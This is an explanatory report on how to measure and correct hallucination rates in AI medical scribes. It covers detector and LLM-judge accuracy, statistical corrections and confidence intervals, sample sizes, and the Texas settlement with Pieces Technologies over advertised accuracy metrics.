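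This is good evidence that a graph can help check general medical statements, but a graph, like any reference work, can't replace a transcript. FAITH would probably give a good score to the claim that ramipril caused a patient's cough, even if nobody in the consultation had suggested it. FAITH also excludes any claim whose concepts it can't find in the graph, so its score covers only part of an answer.

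*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph for terminology and the patient's record for events. To check whether a patient received a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels), the system looks up in the graph which drugs are vasodilators, finds nitroprusside, and then searches the patient's medicines for it with a database query. Queries also suit claims about timing, such as a claim that a patient took a blood thinner in the past 12 hours, because a database can compare times exactly.

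Chatbots that cite web pages also need their citations checked. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into statements and tests whether the cited pages support them. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* reports the results for seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, covering about 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

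Those last two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some answers, unless most answers were very short. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement. The models are no longer current, so the rates mainly show what the test can find.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article on an earlier version of the work, gives an example. A model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The page it cited covered only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and use less energy. The link worked and the topic was close, so a reader who only glanced at the page might have accepted the citation.

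*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup mainly addresses the second, so a statement can pass even if the page supporting it is outdated or unreliable, and a correct statement can fail because the model cited the wrong page.

### Detectors and artificial errors

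Before researchers switched to language models for judging claims, they often used small entailment models. These are cheap and can run on a hospital's own computers, but most were trained on general text. Munnangi and colleagues tested an older one, RoBERTa, and found it consistently less accurate on clinical notes than GPT-4o. GPT-4o recognised 96% of the pairs in which experts thought one text supported the other, but the experts disagreed with 14% of the pairs it accepted.

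Training on medical text does not necessarily help either. In *MedHallu* (2025), a test with 10,000 medical questions and answers, general-purpose language models detected hallucinations better than models tuned for medicine.

*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on artificial and natural errors in summaries of consultations. To create the artificial errors, the researchers chose facts in a summary and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove every trace of them from the transcript. If the summary mentioned knee pain, for example, the edited transcript no longer did. Medical scribes checked all 570 edited transcripts. For the natural errors, four models wrote summaries and clinical experts marked the mistakes.

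A useful detector should give a different score as the number of errors grows, so BN and colleagues measured the correlation between the two:

| Detector | Artificial errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, an entailment model (zero-shot version) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore, an entailment model | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| FENICE, a combination of methods | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Claude counts the errors in one step | 0.34 | 0.19 |
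| Claude lists the facts in both texts, then compares the lists | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE had the highest correlation of any metric on artificial errors and almost none on natural ones, so an evaluator who saw only the artificial-error results would have chosen it. Artificial errors are probably easier for it to detect because deleting a fact from the transcript leaves the summary discussing a symptom that the transcript never mentions. Natural errors are often subtler. For example, the note about ramipril and its transcript cover the same drug and the same event, and differ only in one number.

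BN and colleagues conclude that their detectors based on language models generalise well to real errors. The approach that compares two lists of facts kept most of its correlation, but at 0.36 the correlation is still low and accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of errors. The figures also leave out the direction of each correlation, so a detector whose score moved in the wrong direction would get the same figure.

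When Claude compared the facts in the summary with the full transcript instead of a list of facts, the correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.16. The team had expected the full text to help by supplying context. They suggest that a shorter list may focus the model on the discrepancies. Their figures come from a 2024 model, and a current one may do better with a full transcript.

Tests on natural errors can also mislead if errors are too common in the test set. *MedHal* (2025), a collection of artificial errors for training detectors, uses 170 of these natural examples for testing, and 82 contain a serious hallucination. In the hypothetical trial, only 1.5% of claims are ungrounded. A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of sound claims would raise two or three false alarms on the other 88 examples, which are sound, but about 177 in the trial, nearly twice the number of ungrounded claims.

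## Testing the reviewers and correcting the rate

A measured error rate depends on the reviewers as well as the scribe. Fox and colleagues measured both effects in their August 2026 audit by counting the errors of three commercial scribes, then comparing the judgments that different models and instructions produced on part of the same material.

### The audit of three scribes

The audit used 142 consultations: 57 mock consultations between UK clinicians and actors, 45 simulated US clinic visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565.

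Claude Opus 5, a language model, searched each note twelve times, looking for a different type of error in each of the first eleven searches and for any other error in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared each of those 5,898 with the full note and transcript. Both were told to reject a candidate whenever they could defend doing so. A third model decided when they disagreed.

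The panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which consultations were selected, runs from 27.0% to 35.6%. The rate ranged from 43.4% of notes on the UK consultations to 13.5% on the smallest set of written scenarios, so a different mix of material would have given a different overall rate.

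This figure is not an ungrounded-fact rate, because it includes other kinds of error. Of the 618 upheld errors, 207 were wrong statements and 181 were additions, and both groups consist largely of ungrounded claims. Another 143 were omissions, 46 were irrelevant or misplaced text, and 41 did not fit the classification. Nobody counted the sound claims, so the figure can't be converted to a share of claims. The 618 also include repeats, because several searches could find the same mistake. By one grouping, there were about 265 distinct errors.

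### How the instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, and gave the candidates to Claude Opus 5 again with a more lenient instruction. It now had to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same. They had also stored each model's separate verdicts from the main audit, which allowed four comparisons:

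| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

"Strict" here means that a reviewer needs more proof before counting an error, so the strict instruction gives the lower rate. Augnito's literal judge was strict in the opposite sense, holding the note to a higher standard, and so gave the higher rate.

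If two hospitals gave the same strict instruction to different models, one could therefore report errors in 28% of the notes and the other in 55% of the same notes. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 barely changed the totals, so hospitals would still need to decide what to count even with a larger panel.

The instruction also affected the comparison between products. With the strict instruction, the share of candidates the panel upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. With the lenient instruction, the ratio was 1.2, and the two worse scribes switched ranks. Some of the largest changes were for text under the wrong heading, where the panel upheld 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

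For ungrounded claims, the strict instruction's main weakness is with plans and possibilities recorded as completed actions. Across the whole audit, the panel upheld only 4.5% of candidates of this kind, compared with 32.2% of those about wrong doses or measurements. A dose is easy to check, but a reviewer can usually find some defence for a note that overstates how definite a plan was. Such errors can still be dangerous, since 44 of the 46 upheld in two groups of them received the most serious grade.

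Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld:

| Clinician | Upheld candidates judged genuine | Rejected candidates judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| A physician among the authors | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| An independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The left-hand results suggest that most of the errors the panel counted are real, although the intervals are wide (77% to 99% for the physician). The right-hand results suggest that the panel also rejected many real errors, and that clinicians apply something closer to the lenient standard. That evidence is weaker, because the rejected candidates all came from a group that the panel had rated highly important. The clinicians also accepted 45 of the 46 candidates they saw, so they may have tended to accept any suspected error they were shown. The clinicians saw different candidates, so nobody can calculate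 how often they would have agreed with each other.

The researchers work for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, but used none of its products in the audit. They published the instructions and verdicts, so others can repeat the count with a different standard.

### Disagreement between human reviewers

Using clinicians instead of models doesn't remove the problem. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

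Raw agreement can hide such disagreement when errors are rare, as in the VeriFact study. Suppose that two clinicians check the 6,000 claims in the hypothetical trial and flag 90 each, but only 45 of these are the same claims. They agree on 5,910 claims, or 98.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

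If the two clinicians each flagged 1.5% of claims at random, they would still agree on 97.05%. Their observed agreement was 98.5%, so kappa is (98.5 − 97.05) ÷ (100 − 97.05), or 0.49. Of the 135 claims that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only a third. In the scribe audit, the two models agreed on 86.2% of candidates, with a kappa of 0.44.

Disagreement between clinicians limits how well anyone can test a judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares HealthBench results in which agreement between a model and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and agreement between physicians from 0.57 to 0.73. A judge at that level may be about as reliable as another physician, but the physicians' labels can't show whether it is better.

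Vendors' own evaluations show similar gaps. Fox and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Bergman and colleagues, who all worked for the vendor. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

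A vendor study by Palm and colleagues (2025) used a single yes-or-no question and found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. The rate for physicians suggests that some of what the reviewers counted as hallucination may be normal documentation habits. The difference of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate, provided that the reviewers treated both types of note alike.

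These problems help explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) quotes this range from a review of 30 studies, which attributed it to differences in task and method. The lowest figure, from Asgari and colleagues, is a rate per sentence rather than per note.

Results can be much closer when studies use the same unit. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three earlier audits but only 23% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. However, 15.4% of the notes in that audit had at least one omission, close to the 18% in an outpatient pilot study where physicians reviewed their own AI drafts. The reviewers and products differed, so the similarity may be partly luck.

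### Errors that judges miss

A judge can also be much better at finding some errors than others. The companion paper to the scribe audit, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describes a test with 500 pairs of notes, each pairing an intact note with one that contained a single planted error. The researchers had removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance.

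Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Omissions are probably harder to catch because they leave the judge no text to compare with the transcript. In an earlier study that the paper cites, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to models.

Rewording the instruction and voting across several runs did not help much. Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared under another heading, which is common in clinical notes.

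These results support using judges to count ungrounded claims, but a low omission count from an ordinary judge is almost worthless.

A judge model trained on much the same text as the scribe may also miss mistakes that both would make, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used a model as a judge, and 36 of them used GPT models. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the others was three. None of the studies tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed the same over time.

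Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the vote is wrong about 11% of the time. Li and colleagues chose 0.6 as a plausible worst case for models from one family, and did not base it on measurements on clinical notes.

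*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 134 studies, found that judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, but that their reliability varied substantially between tasks. A hospital therefore has to measure a judge's accuracy on its own notes rather than rely on results from another study.

### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of ungrounded claims it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of grounded claims it does not flag. Suppose the hospital in the hypothetical trial uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.985. The judge flags 72 of the 90 ungrounded claims and about 89 (1.5%) of the 5,910 grounded claims. The total is 161 flags, a rate of 2.7%, although the true rate of ungrounded claims is 1.5%.

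In general, the flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

**flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the trial, this is (0.0268 + 0.985 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.985 − 1) = 0.015, or 1.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the same correction to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so readers who use their formulas for error rates have to swap sensitivity and specificity.

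With this judge, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below about 7% and too low when it is above that. For example, a scribe with a true rate of 20% would have a flagged rate of 17.2%. Uncorrected rates therefore make good and bad scribes look more alike than they are.

The correction works only if the specificity is right. The table shows what happens to the trial's result if the hospital assumes other values:

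| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.990 | 2.1% |
| 0.985 | 1.5% |
| 0.975 | 0.2% |
| 0.970 | Below zero |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity can bring the corrected rate close to zero. Grounded claims outnumber ungrounded ones by 66 to 1, so one percentage point corresponds to 59 false alarms. The sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 0.70 or 0.90 instead of 0.80 gives a corrected rate of 1.7% or 1.3%.

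The correction also applies only to the total. It doesn't show which 89 of the 161 flags are wrong, so a clinician would still have to check all 161 before changing any notes.

### Estimating the judge's accuracy

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the hospital needs claims that people have labelled. It could draw 600 of the 6,000 claims at random and have two clinicians check each one against the transcript, using the same written rule as the judge but without seeing its verdicts. They would then settle their disagreements. At two and a half minutes per verdict, the pace in the VeriFact study, the checking would take each clinician about 25 hours.

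The transcript is a better standard than a clinician's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A hospital that used such notes as the answer key would count some of the clinicians' errors and omissions against the judge.

Suppose that the 600 labels come out as follows:

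| Clinicians' label | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Grounded | 11 | 580 | 591 |

The estimated sensitivity is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, and the estimated specificity is 580 ÷ 591, or 0.981. With these values, the corrected rate is 1.1%. At the judge's real specificity of 0.985, a sample of this size would contain nine false alarms on average. This one contained 11, and the two extra, which occurred by chance, were enough to lower the estimate from 1.5% to 1.1%.

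The claims in the sample have to be chosen at random. If a hospital labels mostly flagged claims to find more errors, false alarms will look far more common than they are, and the hospital will have to weight the results to correct for the imbalance.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the judge's accuracy as well as in the flagged rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance. Here it is in terms of errors, without their small adjustments for limited samples:

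**variance = [*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *R*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*u* + (1 − *R*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*g*] ÷ (*S* + *C* − 1)²**

*F* is the flagged rate among *n* claims, *R* is the corrected rate, *S* is the sensitivity and *C* is the specificity. The labelled sample contains *u* ungrounded and *g* grounded claims. The 95% interval is *R* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

For the trial, the interval runs from zero to 2.6%. More than 80% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so running the judge on thousands of extra notes would barely narrow the interval. The hospital would need more human labels. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 2,300 grounded claims.

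Leaving out this uncertainty is a serious mistake. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. At most accuracy levels, intervals based on its raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, whereas the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### Combining the judge with human labels

The hospital could also ignore the judge. The clinicians found 9 ungrounded claims in 600, which is 1.5%, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 2.5%. This interval is narrower than the one from the corrected judge, even though the judge checked ten times as many claims.

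Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. For a true rate of 1.5% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the judge's specificity must be above about 0.993. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

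*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of both sources. It starts from the human result and adjusts it according to whether the judge considers the labelled sample typical:

**estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in all claims − judge's rate in the sample)**

In the trial, the judge flagged 2.7% of all claims but 3.0% of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample had a slightly higher error rate than the full set. The estimate should therefore be a little below the human rate of 1.5%. The weight *λ* determines the size of this correction. If it is zero, the judge's flags have no effect. A version of the method called PPI++ uses the value that gives the narrowest interval, which here is about 0.4, so the estimate is 1.5% + 0.4 × (2.7% − 3.0%), or 1.4%.

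| Method, with the same 600 labels | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.5% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Judge, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 1.1% | 0% to 2.6% |
| PPI++ | 1.4% | 0.5% to 2.2% |

The PPI++ interval is about as narrow as the one 800 human labels would give without the judge, which is a useful but modest reduction in labeling. All three intervals are rough because the sample contains only nine ungrounded claims and the calculations treat claims in the same note as independent.

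The order of the last two rows reflects a general result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction for sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference also had less bias in the paper's simulations.

The older correction remains valid when the labelled sample has a different error rate from the notes under evaluation, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased in that situation. A hospital might therefore hope to label one scribe's notes, calculate the judge's accuracy once, and use the result for every other scribe.

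This shortcut is risky. Suppose a second scribe also has a true rate of 1.5% but paraphrases more, so the judge's specificity on its notes is only 0.975. The judge flags 3.7% of the claims in those notes. If the hospital corrects that figure with the first scribe's specificity of 0.985, it gets 2.8%, and the second scribe's rate appears to be almost twice the first's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With one judge and the same correction for both models, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33 points less accurate, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Without the correction, it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the difference at 14.9 points,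 about three times its true size.

The cause was a judge that could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends checking Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, separately for each system. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Because the older correction divides by *J*, a small value magnifies every error in the other numbers. The omission detector that caught 36.9% of flawed notes has a *J* of about 0.31, so the correction would more than triple any error in its flagged rate or assumed specificity. PPI++ is less affected by a poor judge because it gives the judge little weight and relies mostly on the human labels.

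A judge with a high *J* can also add little to the human labels if ungrounded claims are rare enough. This is true of the trial's judge, which has a *J* of 0.785.

If the hospital only wants to know whether a scribe is below some limit, it can convert the limit and leave the flagged rate as it is. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this approach:

**limit for the flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × limit for the true rate**

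To meet a 2% limit with the trial's judge, the hospital would have to keep the flagged rate below about 3.1%. The trial's flagged rate of 2.7% is under that, but the hospital would need to leave a margin because the judge's accuracy is uncertain.

### What to disclose with a rate

Few studies give readers enough information to do these calculations. Li and colleagues report that 40% of the studies in the MedJUDGE review did not publish their prompts. Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed 216 publications and found that 211 did not refer to any reporting standard.

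The MEDAI-LLM-SUMM checklist has 24 items for studies of medical summaries. Under the checklist, researchers who use a language model as a judge should report its version, its full prompt, and its agreement with human reviewers. At least two independent experts should assess each summary, and researchers should justify the sample size. Eleven specialists from one country agreed on the items, but they had not yet tried the checklist on real publications.

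MedJUDGE adds requirements that increase with the risk to patients. Checking clinical documentation falls in its middle tier. For this tier, the judge should come from a different model family than the system it checks, specialists from more than one site should validate the judge, and the hospital should recalibrate it every quarter. MedJUDGE also sets numerical limits. For example, a judge's scores should vary by less than 5% when the same content appears in a different order. Li and colleagues describe these limits as starting points that still need testing.

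Fiedler asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and for a statement of whether and how the rate was corrected, whether different systems share a labelled sample, and which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers.

Wording that looks like a minor detail can also change what a rate means. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted only major or critical gaps as missing. A hospital can avoid this problem by publishing the definition and the raw counts with the result. For the trial, a full disclosure could look like this:

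| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two clinicians with no ties to the vendor, and their specialties; a third settled disagreements |
| Instruction | The full written rule, the judge's prompt, and the documents that both could consult |
| Model versions | Name, version, settings and dates of use for the scribe, the claim splitter and the judge |
| Agreement | The clinicians agreed on 594 of 600 claims (kappa 0.66); both flagged 6 of the 12 that either flagged |
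| Labelled sample | 600 claims drawn at random from 6,000; the judge flagged 7 of the 9 ungrounded claims and 11 of the 591 grounded ones |
| Result | 161 claims flagged (2.7%); 1.4% after PPI++, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.2% |

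## How many outputs to review

Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the hypothetical trial's rates would only be estimates, because the hospital checked 200 notes out of the many thousands the scribe will write. Reviewers found a major error in 12 of the 200, or 6%. If the scribe's long-run rate really is 6%, about 95% of random samples of 200 would contain between 6 and 18 notes with a major error, so the hospital could measure anything from 3% to 9% without any change in the scribe.

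Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and it is larger relative to the error rate when errors are rarer. If a scribe makes some serious error in 0.5% of notes, a sample of 200 notes contains one on average. But more than a third of such samples contain none, and about a quarter contain two or more.

### An interval around the rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook version for a rate *p* measured on *n* notes is:

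***p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

For 12 of 200 notes, this gives 2.7% to 9.3%. The formula is unreliable for small samples and rare errors. If reviewers find no errors, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the scribe never makes errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Many studies report no statistics at all. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any.

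Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result. If the true rate were 3.5%, a sample of 200 would contain 7 bad notes on average, and 12 would be about as far above 7 as chance usually allows. If it were 10.2%, the average would be about 20, and 12 would be about as far below. With *z* = 1.96, the formula is:

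**[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

The trial's interval is therefore about 3.5% to 10.2%. For a clinic that drafts 50,000 notes a year, that means roughly 1,700 to 5,100 notes with a major error. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many notes. If 800 notes had the same 6% rate, the interval would still run from 4.6% to 7.9%.

### When reviewers find nothing

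Suppose that reviewers check *n* notes and none has a major error. The true rate could still be above zero, and the hospital needs to know how high it could be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* notes are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

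***p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

If reviewers find no major errors in n notes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For a trial of 200 notes, that limit is about 1.5%. At 50,000 notes a year, this would still allow up to 750 notes with a major error. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if reviewers find one error and 6.3 if they find two.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

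Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

By the rule of three, a company would need to review about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to support such a claim. If it found one, the upper bound on the rate would rise to about 1.6 per 100,000. Pieces had enough outputs to review, having generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But checking 300,000 of them by hand would be impractical, because it would take more than 360,000 hours at the pace of the VeriFact clinicians, assuming 30 claims per summary.

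Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picked summaries at random and that a second AI checked them against the medical record for possible severe hallucinations. A physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries. This is a reasonable way to search for rare errors, but the measured rate depends on how many the second AI misses. If it caught only half, the company would have to screen 600,000 summaries without a confirmed case to support a rate of 1 per 100,000. That rate could also refer to summaries, sentences or claims, and 300,000 claims would come from only 10,000 summaries of 30 claims each.

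Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated Pieces under the state's deceptive trade practices law and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The Texas Attorney General's Office (2024) alleged that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The announcement included no measured rate of its own, so it doesn't establish how often the software made severe errors.

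Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that no evidence showed any risk to the public. It also said that the industry had no standard way to classify the risk of hallucinations in summaries of hospital stays, so Pieces had built its own.

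The agreement imposed no fine. Its main requirement is that when Pieces uses a metric in its advertising, it must either disclose "the meaning or definition of such metric" and how it is calculated (Law360, *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement*, 2024) or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Pieces also agreed not to misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods, and to tell customers about the type of data or models used in training, known limitations, and uses that could harm patients. The terms last five years, although Pieces can ask to end them after one year.

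The disclosure duty would let a hospital do the arithmetic above if the description of the method includes the number of outputs reviewed. In October 2026, Texas used the same body of law again to sue OpenAI, a much larger company, over its claims about ChatGPT's safety (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

### Claims in one note are not independent

The trial's 6,000 claims came from 200 notes, and claims in the same note are not independent because they share a recording, a speaker and a set of topics. If the microphone was too far from the patient, several claims may be wrong together, so the thirtieth claim from that note adds less information than a claim from a new consultation. If each claim were a separate draw, the ungrounded-fact rate of 1.5% would have an interval of 1.2% to 1.8%, but that interval is probably too narrow.

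The *design effect* measures this loss. Leslie Kish developed it in the 1960s for surveys that sample several people from one neighbourhood, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same person. With *m* claims per note:

**design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation**

The correlation is 0 if errors fall at random across notes and 1 if each note is entirely right or entirely wrong. With 30 claims per note and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The 6,000 claims therefore give about as much precision as 2,450 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

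The value of 0.05 is an assumption, but correlations of this size have been measured. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) scored a name-recognition program on 14,041 sentences from 946 documents. The correlation within a document was 0.063 for whether a sentence was among the worst-scoring 10%, and 0.050 for the worst-scoring 5%. Recognising names is a different task from writing notes, so a hospital should estimate the correlation from its own data. The trial's 90 ungrounded claims are in 60 notes. If 30 of those notes had one claim each and 30 had two, the correlation would be below 0.01. If 54 had one each and the other six had six each, it would be slightly above 0.05.

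Outputs are often more correlated when a study collects several for the same input. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each prompt. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an experiment on errors in an AI agent's stored information, included 360 runs on 36 facts.

| Data | Items per group | Correlation | Items | Equivalent independent items |
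|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the trial | 30 per note | 0.05 | 6,000 | 2,450 |
| Responses in *Who Gets Named* | 20 per prompt | 0.258 | 2,400 | 407 |
| Runs in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* | 10 per fact | 0.077 | 360 | 213 |

Even a low correlation can increase the sample size a study needs. In the experiment on stored information, a comparison needed 164 runs per group instead of the 97 it would have needed if the runs had been independent. The effect can be larger. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing model tests, cites work showing that the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) can more than triple once the calculation allows for repeated sampling of the same item. If the standard error triples, 900 outputs give only as much information as 100 independent ones.

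### Resampling by consultation

A hospital can also use its own data to account for how much the errors cluster. For the trial, a computer draws 200 consultations at random from the 200 reviewed, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. Each time it draws a consultation, it includes all 30 claims in the note. It calculates the ungrounded-fact rate for this new set, repeats the process 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

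This method is called the *cluster bootstrap*, and the computer has to draw whole consultations. In *Who Gets Named*, drawing individual responses instead of whole prompts made the intervals about a third too narrow. The trial's interval would be roughly 1.0% to 2.0% if six notes had six ungrounded claims each, and about 1.2% to 1.8% if the errors were spread more evenly, in ones and twos.

The bootstrap needs a fair number of consultations and some errors. If none of the 200 notes has a major error, no resample will have one either, so the interval is again 0% to 0%. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues found that with small clustered samples, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

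The method used to calculate a confidence interval can change the conclusion. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, an interval based on the design effect included zero, so the difference between two groups could have been chance, but the cluster bootstrap's interval for the same difference excluded zero. The paper relies on the bootstrap because it works with the statistic itself rather than an approximate correction. However, 36 facts is a small number to resample, so the result is better treated as borderline.

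### Repeated runs

A scribe may write a different note each time it processes the same recording. Running all 200 consultations five times would produce 1,000 notes, but if the correlation between runs were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 333 independent notes. More runs could never raise that above 400. Reviewing a note from a new consultation takes no longer than reviewing a repeat, so new consultations are a better use of reviewers' time.

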